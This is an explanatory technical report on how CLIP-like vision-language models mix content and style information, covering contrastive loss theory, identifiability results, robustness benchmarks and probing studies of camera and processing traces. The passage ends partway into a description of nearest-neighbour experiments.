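# Content and style in CLIP-like vision-language models: why the two are mixed, and whether augmentation that separates them improves robustness

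## How CLIP classifies images, and what content, style and distribution shift mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that links images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It learns from images on the web and their captions. After training, it can classify images without labelled examples. A user types the category names, and the model picks the one that best fits the image. Later models such as ALIGN, MetaCLIP and SigLIP also train an image encoder and a text encoder together, and "CLIP-like" refers to all such models.

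The numbers that a CLIP-like model computes for a picture depend on the object in it, but also on whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing, what is in the background, and sometimes which camera took it. Changing any of these can change the category the model picks, even when the object stays the same. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep information about what an image shows and remove information about how it is shown, usually by deliberately altering images or captions during extra training. This report is about whether that makes the models more reliable on unfamiliar images.

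The behaviour of CLIP-like encoders matters outside the laboratory because many current systems use them. According to *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026), CLIP is among the most widely adopted vision encoders for multimodal language models (language models that accept images), and it is also used for object detection, segmentation, video understanding and image generation. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) paired 70 vision encoders with three small language models, and encoders from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families ranked highest.

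### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of several hundred numbers, called the input's features or embedding. Image and text vectors have the same number of entries and share one space, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying them entry by entry, and adding up the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

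Training proceeds in batches of *K* image-caption pairs. The encoders produce *K* image vectors and *K* text vectors, which give *K*² cosines. Write *s*<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine between image *i* and caption *j*. The true pairs are those with *i* = *j*. For the direction from images to captions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

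The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among the *K* on offer. A second term, from captions to images, does the same with the roles exchanged, and CLIP minimises the average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right)$$

This is the symmetric form of InfoNCE, a contrastive loss. Its numerator pulls true pairs together, while its denominator spreads the vectors out, as Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) explain in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. Without the denominator, the encoders could achieve perfect similarity by mapping every input to the same vector. With it, this mapping gives each caption a probability of 1/*K* and a loss of log *K*, which is no better than guessing.

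The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in cosine similarity affects the loss. Radford and colleagues made τ a learned parameter but capped 1/τ at 100, so τ cannot fall below 0.01. The loss formula does not use object categories. Any information that helps distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch lowers the loss, and this can include style, because a caption may include the word "sketch".

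### From matching captions to naming objects

Zero-shot classification uses the same two encoders. To tell dogs from wolves, a user writes one prompt per class, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The model then divides the cosine between the image vector and each prompt vector by the temperature, exponentiates the results and normalises them to sum to 1, as in the loss, but with class prompts in place of captions.

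Take a photograph of a dog with a cosine of 0.28 to the dog prompt and 0.25 to the wolf prompt (invented figures, at CLIP's lowest temperature of 0.01). The scaled scores are 28 and 25, and the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{25}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

At a temperature of 1 the same cosines would give 51%. So CLIP's confident answers can rest on very small differences in angle.

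If a sketch of the same dog replaces the photograph, the cosine to "a photo of a dog" might drop to 0.245 while the cosine to the wolf prompt stays at 0.25. The angle between the image vector and the dog prompt would have grown by about two degrees. The scaled scores would be 24.5 and 25, so the probability of "dog" would fall to about 38% and the model would answer "wolf".

Whether a change of style causes an error depends on the direction in which it moves the image vector, as well as the distance. Let **u** be the image vector and **t**<sub>dog</sub> and **t**<sub>wolf</sub> the text vectors, all of length 1. The lead of "dog" over "wolf" is **u** · (**t**<sub>dog</sub> − **t**<sub>wolf</sub>). If changing a photo to a sketch adds a displacement **d** to the image vector, the lead changes by **d** · (**t**<sub>dog</sub> − **t**<sub>wolf</sub>), apart from a rescaling that cannot alter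 the lead's sign. Prompts for similar animals have similar vectors. If the cosine between them is 0.9, their difference has a length of about 0.45, and a displacement of 0.07 in the worst direction, or 7% of the image vector's length, is enough to wipe out a lead of 0.03. The same displacement at right angles to the difference would not change which class scores higher. An image vector can therefore contain a lot of information about style without causing errors between these two classes, so showing that the information is present does not show that it does harm.

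The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also averaged the text vectors of several templates for each class, which is called prompt ensembling. Because changing the template changes accuracy, the class and template parts of a text vector must interact. If the vector were simply their sum, a new template would add the same amount to every class's score and (again apart from rescaling) would not change the ranking.

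### Content, style and spurious cues

Content, in this literature, means the factors that determine an image's label. Style means the factors that can change without changing the label, such as medium, colour or background. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CLAP*, who developed two of the methods for separating them, write this down as a model of how the data arise. Hidden content variables **c** and hidden style variables **s** together generate both the image **x** and the text **t**, but the label *y* depends on content alone:

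$$\mathbf{s} := g_s(\mathbf{c}), \quad \mathbf{x} := g_x(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{s}), \quad \mathbf{t} := g_t(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{s}), \quad y := g_y(\mathbf{c})$$

The model also has random noise in each variable, which the equations leave out. Daunhawer and colleagues instead define content as whatever stays the same across a training pair, and the two definitions may include different factors.

Whether a feature is content or style depends on the task. Colour is style when the classes are cars and chairs, but content when they are ripe and unripe bananas. Medium is style in almost every benchmark in this field, but it would be content for someone sorting a museum archive into prints and photographs. Fur texture is harder to place. It helps to identify a dog in a photograph, but a line drawing can show a dog without it. The definition above would therefore count fur texture as style, although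 few people would want a classifier of photographs to ignore it.

Spurious cues can arise because content influences style, as in the model's first equation. A spurious cue is a property that goes with a label in the training data without determining it. For example, polar bears tend to stand on snow, so snow goes with the label "polar bear". A classifier that relies on snow will do well on images like these but poorly on a polar bear in a zoo. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists texture and object backgrounds among the cues that classifiers commonly learn.

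Their experiments include an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, of red and blue handwritten digits in two classes. A digit's shape predicts its label correctly about 75% of the time. In the training images, colour is on average a better guide than shape, but in one of the test settings the link between colour and label is reversed. An ordinarily trained network scored 10.0% in that setting, where random guessing would score 50%, because it had learned to rely on colour. The dataset's designers knew which cue was spurious because they had added it, but nobody has that knowledge about millions of web images.

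CLIP-like features are entangled if they mix content and style, so that a change of style moves the vector and can change the prediction. In the example of the dog sketch, the prediction changes if the shift in medium pushes the vector across the boundary between two prompts. This can happen without a spurious cue in the strict sense, such as wolves appearing more often than dogs in sketches.

### Three kinds of robustness

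A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Papers on content and style tend to claim general "robustness", but they measure at least three separate things.

A domain here is a group of images that share an origin or style, such as cartoons. A model is robust to new domains if it still classifies images correctly when they come from another medium, place or collection.

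To test robustness to prompt wording, researchers change the text and keep the images the same. Cai and colleagues found that plain CLIP's accuracy on VLCS, a small collection of everyday photographs, was 76.4% with the bare class name and 82.4% with "a photo of a [class]". On the much larger DomainNet, the same change made almost no difference (57.8% and 57.7%).

Adversarial robustness concerns tiny changes to an image that an attacker computes to cause errors. One common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the changes too small to matter to a person. Cai and colleagues ran 20 such steps with a limit of 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. CLIP's accuracy on VLCS fell from 76.4% to 2.0%.

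Success on one of these is weak evidence for success on another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They distinguished synthetic shifts, which modify existing images with noise, blur, style transfer or adversarial changes, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images from another source. Robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. This gives reason to doubt that training on artificially altered images will prepare a model for real sketches or unfamiliar places. None of the 204 models was CLIP, so the study doesn't establish whether the same is true of CLIP-like models, but it is a reason to test them on each kind of shift separately.

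### The test datasets

Cai and colleagues used four datasets that sort their images by domain. The counts below follow Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | photographs from four older datasets: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clip art, product images, real-world photos |
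| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches |

The classes in PACS are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. VLCS has bird, car, chair, dog and person, and *Bringing Equity to Classification* (2023) describes its domains as harder to tell apart than those of PACS. OfficeHome covers everyday objects, and its product images have no background. The domains in VLCS differ in the source of their photographs, whereas *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) describes the shift in the other three datasets as one of style. A gain on VLCS is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a change of medium.

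The domains within a dataset also differ widely in difficulty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on all but one of a dataset's domains, and tested it on the one left out. On PACS it scored 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches. On DomainNet it scored about 61% on real photos and about 13% on quick drawings. An average over domains, the main figure Cai and colleagues report, can hide a very low score on one of them. Plain CLIP also already averages about 96% on PACS, so no method can add more than about four points there.

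A second group of tests builds on ImageNet:

- ImageNetV2 is a fresh collection of photographs that repeats the procedure behind the original test set.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Its makers downloaded a large number of labelled images and kept the failures.

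### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness, because a classifier that is more accurate on ordinary images tends to be more accurate on shifted ones too. Taori and colleagues compare a model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, while the first model's drops by 5.

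Their remedy is to ask what accuracy under shift one should expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. They took 78 models with standard ImageNet training, plotted accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the ordinary set, and fitted a line (after a logit transformation of both axes). For ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect, with an *r*² of 1.00 after rounding. Call the fitted prediction β. The effective robustness of a model *f* is its accuracy under shift beyond that prediction:

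$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually reach 68% under some shift, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. Then the model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points.

A method can gain effective robustness by lowering accuracy on ordinary images, so a positive value does not show that the method is useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images with the intervention minus its accuracy without it. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5, meaning that the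 training lowered accuracy on the test on average.

A single baseline line does not fit the results on ImageNet-A. Its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so weaker models score close to chance and accuracy climbs steeply for stronger ones. The baseline β also comes from models trained on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP was not, so ordinary ImageNet photographs do not match its training data as closely as they match theirs. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP had much higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models. Its training data may explain much of that, since larger and more diverse training sets were the only intervention that Taori and colleagues found to help on several natural shifts.

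## What the contrastive loss keeps and what it discards

A CLIP-like model learns to encode whatever helps it match images with captions, so the wording of the captions strongly affects whether its features include style. For example, if a batch contains a photograph of a cat captioned "a photo of a cat" and a sketch of a cat captioned "a sketch of a cat", encoding style helps the model match each image with its caption.

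If the image encoder ignores the medium and gives both pictures the same vector, each caption has the same cosine to both pictures. Each picture then gets a probability of 1/2, and the loss from captions to images is ln 2, or about 0.69 per pair. The text encoder cannot bring the average loss from images to captions below this either. If it moves "a photo of a cat" closer to the shared image vector, the loss for the photograph falls, but the loss for the sketch rises by more. The lowest loss this model can achieve is therefore 0.69 per pair, the same as guessing.

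When captions name the style, a model can lower its contrastive loss by keeping style information. For example, if the encoders record the medium, each true pair might have a cosine similarity of 0.30 and each false pair 0.25 (invented figures). At CLIP's lowest temperature of 0.01, the loss is then ln(1 + e<sup>−5</sup>), or about 0.007.

The result reverses if both captions are "a cat". The two captions then have the same vector, so the loss from images to captions is 0.69 whatever the image encoder does. The loss from captions to images is 0.69 if both pictures have the same cosine to "a cat", and higher if they don't. With cosines of 0.30 and 0.25, it would average about 2.5. Training therefore pushes the image encoder to give both pictures the same cosine to "a cat", regardless of medium. The image vectors can still encode the medium, because two vectors can have the same cosine to "a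 cat" and differ in another direction.

How much recording style lowers the loss also depends on the other pairs in the batch. If the sketch showed a dog, the encoder could tell the pairs apart by the animal alone. But if ten pairs in a batch show cats, and their captions differ only in details that the encoder ignores, the average loss over those ten pairs is at least ln 10, or about 2.3.

### A theorem for pairs of images

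Identifiability theory is about which hidden factors a model can recover from data alone. The central result for contrastive training on pairs of images is from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). The second image in each pair is an augmented copy of the first, for instance cropped or recoloured.

In their model, a rendering function **f** turns hidden content **c** and hidden style **s** into an image. The augmented image has the same content, but a random subset of its style variables takes new values:

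$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{s}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{c},\tilde{\mathbf{s}})$$

Content here means whatever is always the same in both members of a pair. In the model, content can influence style, and the variables within each group can depend on one another.

The theorem is about a simplified version of the contrastive loss. For an encoder **g** with outputs between 0 and 1, it is

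$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{g}) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{g}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big\|^2 - H\big(\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The first term measures how far apart the two outputs of a pair are, and it corresponds to the numerator of InfoNCE. *H* is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the whole available space. It corresponds to the denominator. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

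- The rendering function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so different hidden factors always give different images.
- The hidden factors are continuous, and nearly every combination of values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value close to the old one.
- The encoder is smooth and has exactly as many output dimensions as there are content variables.

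The theorem is that, under these assumptions, any encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss block-identifies the content. This means its output equals **h**(**c**) for some invertible function **h**, so the output contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else.

The proof first constructs an encoder with zero loss. This encoder inverts the rendering function, discards the style and rescales the content variables so that they spread evenly over the unit cube. Both images in a pair have the same content, so the distance term is zero, and an even spread over the unit cube has the maximum entropy, which is also zero. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must therefore give both images in a pair the same output and spread its outputs evenly.

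Suppose the output of such an encoder changed with a style variable, such as brightness. Augmentation sometimes changes brightness without changing anything else that could compensate, so some pairs would get two different outputs. The distance term would then be above zero, but it must be zero at the minimum. The output can therefore depend only on content.

The proof must also show that no content is lost. Intuitively, the entropy term prevents this loss, because an encoder that dropped a content variable would have less variation to spread over the cube. To prove it, von Kügelgen and colleagues use an earlier result by Zimmermann and colleagues that a smooth map must be invertible if it turns one suitable distribution into another. A counterexample below shows that this step needs more assumptions than the theorem makes.

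### From a second image to a caption

A caption is not an altered copy of an image. It has properties that no image has, such as phrasing, and it leaves out much of what an image contains. Daunhawer and colleagues therefore gave each modality its own rendering function and its own private factors, **m**<sub>1</sub> for images and **m**<sub>2</sub> for text:

$$\mathbf{x}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{s},\mathbf{m}_1), \qquad \mathbf{x}_2 = \mathbf{f}_2(\mathbf{c},\tilde{\mathbf{s}},\mathbf{m}_2)$$

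Their theorem shows that two separate encoders also block-identify the content under the symmetric form of the loss. The proof's one new argument is that an image's private factors are independent of everything in its caption, so the text encoder cannot reproduce them, and an image vector that varied with them would often fail to match its caption's vector.

They tested this on 125,000 computer-rendered scenes with generated captions. Each scene shows an object, such as a cow or a teapot, in front of a coloured background. The caption always gives the object's shape and position correctly. It also names the object's colour, but the word comes from one of three colour lists, chosen at random, so the image doesn't fully determine it. Rotation, spotlight position and background colour affect only the image, while the caption's sentence pattern, one of five, affects only the text.

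The trained encoders recorded shape and position well once they had three or four output dimensions, and with more dimensions they also recorded the object's colour. They mostly dropped the factors found only in images, however many dimensions they had. But they kept some information about phrasing, since a classifier could recover the sentence pattern from the text features with 48% to 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete choice, while the theorem assumes continuous factors.

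The theorem treats a caption as a single object with hidden factors. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to individual words and phrases to explain why CLIP is poor at capturing how they combine.

### How much style remains in simulations

Both groups also ran simulations in which they knew every hidden variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used five content variables, five style variables, and a random neural network in place of the rendering function. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE, then used nonlinear regression to predict the hidden variables from its features. Daunhawer and colleagues added private variables and a second rendering function. The scores below are *R*², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

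| Simulated data | von Kügelgen and colleagues: content | Style | Daunhawer and colleagues: content | Style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every style variable changes in every pair | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| As above, with dependence within each group of variables | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| As above, and style also depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

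In every run, the encoders recovered content almost perfectly and the private factors scored 0.00. When style depended on content, regression could also predict most of the style from the features.

Part of the reason is that content and style are correlated. If polar bears usually stand on snow, features that record only the animal still allow a good guess about the background. So style can be predictable even when the encoder keeps only content, as in the theorem. This complicates measuring entanglement, because a classifier that predicts style from the features may be using only the content that correlates with it.

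The other reason is spare capacity. When content variables depend on one another, they fit in fewer dimensions. In the third row, the content needed only about three of the five output dimensions, and the encoder used the rest for style. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave encoders more dimensions than there were content variables, the encoders also used the surplus for style, because this raises the entropy. With too few dimensions, the encoders learned a compressed mixture of the content.

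Spare dimensions seem to encode information that the two halves of a pair partly share. In these simulations, a style variable that changes takes its old value plus some noise, so its values in the two halves remain roughly similar. The private factors have no such overlap, and the encoders dropped them. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning without a limit on capacity can encode any shared factor, even one that differs somewhat between image and caption. CLIP's features have several hundred dimensions, and nobody knows how many content factors web images have, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match closely.

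### Captions that leave things out or get them wrong

Real captions do not divide neatly into parts that always match the image and parts that vary. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a list of describable factors, such as shape, size and colour, and examines what happens to each when the caption is written. Cai also led the work on CLAP.

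They distinguish two kinds of mismatch. Selection bias means that the caption leaves a factor out. Perturbation bias means that the caption includes it but sometimes gives the wrong value. Their example is a picture of a large black cat with a caption that calls the cat red. Size is missing because of selection bias and colour is wrong because of perturbation bias, so only shape survives. If *T* is the set of factors that captions express and *P* is the set they sometimes get wrong, the retained factors are

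$$R = T \setminus P$$

They prove that encoders at the minimum of the simplified loss depend only on the factors in *R*. This holds for any causal relations among the factors, so the proof doesn't require the assumption that content influences style and not the reverse. What the encoder keeps therefore depends on the captions. For example, it keeps the medium if captions always name it correctly, because medium then belongs to *R*, and drops it if they never name it.

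A corollary is that leaving exactly those factors that will differ between training and use out of the captions makes the encoder more robust, because it will then depend only on the stable ones. This is a theoretical argument for editing text, as CLAP does. A model that has to serve many purposes instead needs captions that describe as much as possible.

This theorem guarantees less than the previous two. An earlier version of the paper also claimed that different values of the retained factors always give different features. The revised version claims this only for small changes in those factors, so two very different images might still get the same feature vector.

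The reason is a counterexample with two retained factors, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An encoder can map them to a point in a disk, at distance √*u*<sub>1</sub> from the centre and angle 4π*u*<sub>2</sub>. The angle goes around the disk twice as *u*<sub>2</sub> runs from 0 to 1. The points still cover the disk evenly, and another smooth map can turn the disk into a square while keeping the spread even. If both encoders do this, their outputs agree for every pair and have maximum entropy, so the loss is at its minimum. Yet *u*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = 0.7 give the same output for the same *u*<sub>1</sub>.

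The counterexample also meets the assumptions of the theorems by von Kügelgen and colleagues and by Daunhawer and colleagues. The last step of their proofs, which infers that the map is invertible because its outputs are evenly spread, therefore fails without further conditions. The proofs still rule out dependence on style, but they no longer show that the features contain all the information about the content. The trained encoders do not seem to fold the data in this way, because a two-to-one map would have lowered the *R*² for content well below 1.

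Cai and colleagues tested the effect of captions in simulations with ten describable factors. In one simulation, the captions left out two factors and sometimes misstated two others. When all factors were independent, regression on the learned features recovered the other six factors with an *R*² of at least 0.95, and these four with at most 0.01. When the factors depended on one another, the *R*² for these four was between 0.53 and 0.68. So removing a factor from the captions stops the features from depending on it directly, but they can still predict it if it is related to factors the captions keep.

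The simulations also included a classification task in which the distribution of two factors shifted at test time, but the labels did not depend on either factor. Encoders trained on suitably incomplete or perturbed text performed better under this shift. On regression tasks without a shift, encoders trained on fuller text did better. These results match the trade-off in the theory, although the experimenters knew in advance which factors would shift.

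Another experiment used real photographs of objects that vary in seven independent factors, including colour, shape and size. When the captions named only the colour, the features predicted colour almost perfectly and the other factors poorly. This remained true when the encoders had up to four dimensions for this one factor. The result fits the idea that spare capacity goes to partly shared information, because the captions contained no information about the omitted factors.

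### From the simplified loss to CLIP's

All three theorems assume unlimited data and an encoder that has reached the global minimum of the loss, whereas real training uses a finite number of pairs and may not reach that minimum. They also concern only the simplified loss. Cai and colleagues found that even for very large batches, InfoNCE differs from the simplified loss because it has an average over similarities in place of the entropy. The two losses need not have the same minimum, so nobody has proved the theorems for the loss that CLIP minimises. The evidence that the conclusions carry over comes from the simulations, which used forms of InfoNCE.

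The assumption of continuous factors may matter more. If content varies continuously, no two images have exactly the same content, so content alone can identify every pair. But object categories are discrete. Two pictures of cats share a category, and anything else that the captions mention, such as the medium, can distinguish them. Daunhawer and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation with discrete content. The encoders captured a significant amount of style when the content variables had only a few possible values, and less when the variables had more.

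The two cats also show how the real loss can depart from the theorem about perturbed captions. Suppose the captions are swapped in one batch out of ten, so that the photograph is called a sketch and the sketch a photograph. According to the theorem, an encoder at the minimum should ignore a factor that captions sometimes get wrong. But a model that records the medium and matches it to the caption with 90% confidence has an average loss of

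$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

A model that ignores the medium still has a loss of 0.69. The contrastive loss therefore favors keeping style when the object does not determine the match, even if captions are only usually correct about the style. This does not happen in the theorem's setting, where continuous content already identifies every pair and fills every output dimension.

### Two meanings of "content"

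The theorems define content as what a pair shares. A classifier's user wants the factors that determine the label. These definitions agree on some properties of an image and disagree on others:

| Property of the image | Do captions state it? | Does it determine the label? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | Yes | Yes | The encoder keeps it, as the user wants |
| Medium, where captions say "sketch" | Yes | No | The encoder keeps it, though the label does not need it |
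| Dog breed, where captions say only "dog" | No | Yes, if the classes are breeds | The encoder drops it, though the label needs it |
| Sensor noise | No | No | The encoder drops it, as the user wants |

The second row is the source of entanglement in CLIP. To the contrastive loss, a medium that captions state reliably is content in the same sense as the animal. (The last row is not quite right for trained models. Their features contain traces of the camera, which the theory does not predict.)

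What the loss keeps also depends on the pairing when both items in a pair are images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentation then determines what counts as style. In their tests on rendered objects, different augmentations made encoders discard different factors.

Keeping both medium and animal would be less of a problem if each had its own coordinates, because a user could then delete the ones for medium. Nothing in the loss favors this separation. Block-identifiability allows the embedding to be any invertible function of the retained factors, including one that mixes them in every coordinate. Similarly, rotating all image and text vectors together doesn't change CLIP's loss, which depends only on cosines, so no coordinate has a special meaning.

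The mixing may still be fairly simple. In the simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, linear regression recovered content nearly as well as nonlinear regression, with an *R*² between 0.97 and 1.00. Cai and colleagues found a similar result and list the reason as an open question. If CLIP's features are mixed in a similarly simple way, a small network may be able to separate medium from object after training, though the theorems don't guarantee this.

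Information that is not needed to predict the label can still be useful for other tasks. The 2025 paper *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* treats any information in the image features beyond what the text requires as nuisance, and adds a penalty that removes it by compressing the features. Moderate compression made the features substantially better for generating captions but worse for retrieval, which means finding the image or text that matches a query. Strong compression harmed both. Retrieval is close to the task CLIP trains on, and picking out one image among many similar ones is easier with details that a classifier could ignore.

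### What web captions mention

The factors that CLIP-like models should keep therefore depend partly on which ones appear in web captions. Cai and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They chose 146 concepts in 15 groups and counted how many captions contain each concept or a related expression. The average concept in the colour group appeared in 2.16% of captions, and the average object in 1.63%. The average was 0.0118% for post-processing terms, such as "sepia" or "tilt-shift", and 0.0003% for stereotypes about people.

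These figures are word counts, so they do not show how often captions omit something visible. If only one image in 10,000 were sepia, the word would appear in just 0.01% of captions even if every sepia image's caption mentioned it. Measuring selection bias would require checking the images as well. The list also contains no artistic medium, such as sketch, painting or cartoon, so it provides little evidence about the styles that vary in PACS or DomainNet.

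The same study tested two OpenCLIP models on up to 200 Flickr images per concept. The models did better on types of concept that often appear in captions, such as animals and objects, than on types that rarely do, such as emotions and character traits. This is consistent with the theory, but it could also be because concepts like "nervous" are harder to recognise in a photograph than concepts like "giraffe".

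Most likely, some captions mention the medium and others do not. The theorem by Cai and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that captions always leave out the same factors. *SmartCLIP* (2025) addresses the related problem that several captions of one image may describe different parts of it. It uses a network that selects, for each caption, only the feature dimensions for the concepts in that caption. According to the paper, longer captions are not a simple solution because they tend to make the model entangle many concepts in one representation.

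In the two-cat example, even an occasional mention seems to be enough for a model to keep the medium. Suppose the captions name it in one batch out of ten and read "a cat" in the rest. The text encoder can place "a cat" halfway between "a photo of a cat" and "a sketch of a cat", where it has the same cosine to both pictures. Recording the medium then leaves the loss at 0.69 in the nine batches that do not mention it and brings it close to zero in the tenth, so the average falls from 0.69 to about 0.62.

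## Style and camera information in frozen features

Some web captions name the medium of an image, but hardly any mention the file's compression or the camera's maker. According to the theory, an encoder that minimizes the loss drops factors that captions never express. Yet a simple classifier can recover information about compression and cameras from the features of trained CLIP-like models.

Researchers usually test for such information with a linear probe. They freeze an encoder's weights, compute the features of many images, and train a linear classifier to predict some property from these features. If the classifier predicts the property better than chance on new images, the features encode it.

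Features can contain information that has no effect on the predicted class, as in the example of the dog and the wolf. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the predictions change.

### Reading the camera from an image vector

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) probed 47 frozen encoders from three families. Twenty-four are CLIP-like models, including versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Eleven are supervised models, trained to predict ImageNet labels. The other twelve are self-supervised models, such as DINOv2 and MoCo v3, trained on images alone to give altered copies of a picture similar features.

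Some probes predicted how a file had changed after the photograph was taken. Ramos and colleagues made these changes using six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening, three sizes, and four interpolation methods (formulas for computing new pixels when an image is resized). They chose the setting for each training image at random, so the probes could not infer it from the object in the picture.

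On ImageNet, CLIP-like models predicted compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, but the best models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. An OpenCLIP model with a ConvNeXt image encoder (a convolutional network) scored highest on all four. Several supervised ConvNeXt models also did well, and self-supervised models generally did worst.

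Nobody can change which camera took a photo after it is taken, so the probes for camera properties needed photos with known settings. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 images from Flickr along with their Exif data, which is stored in the image file and records the camera and its settings. The dataset, FlickrExif, covers 2000 to 2024 and includes at most ten images per photographer per month. No photographer has images in both the training and test sets.

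A probe might still predict the camera from the subject, because people who photograph birds tend to use long lenses. The team therefore masked the central 95% of each image, which left the encoders unable to recognise ImageNet objects. Even so, with every CLIP-like model, a probe identified the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Some supervised models stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised model passed 30%. Model families differed less on camera information than on image processing, and self-supervised models did best on some camera properties.

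Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subject matter helps predict the camera. Probing whole images may therefore overstate how much information in the features comes from the camera itself, while probing masked images may understate it because most of the pixels are gone.

Another test, which needed no probe, checked whether the images with the most similar features to a given photograph came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. With CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel version), 70.0% of the ten nearest neighbours came from the same type, compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. But SigLIP scored 59.0%, hardly more than the self-supervised MoCo v3 at 58.3%, so the gap between CLIP and DINOv2 is not typical of vision-language and self-supervised models. The images were also unmasked, so some matches may reflect content, since people may photograph different things with phones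 than with other cameras.

### Effects on nearest neighbours

To see whether processing affects the recognition of objects, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the labels of the most similar training images. They varied which training images shared the test image's processing:

| Setup | Training images of the correct class | Training images of other classes |
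|---|---|---|
| All-same (baseline) | Same processing as the test image | Same |
| All-diff | Different | Different |
| Pos-same | Same | Different |
| Neg-same | Different | Same |

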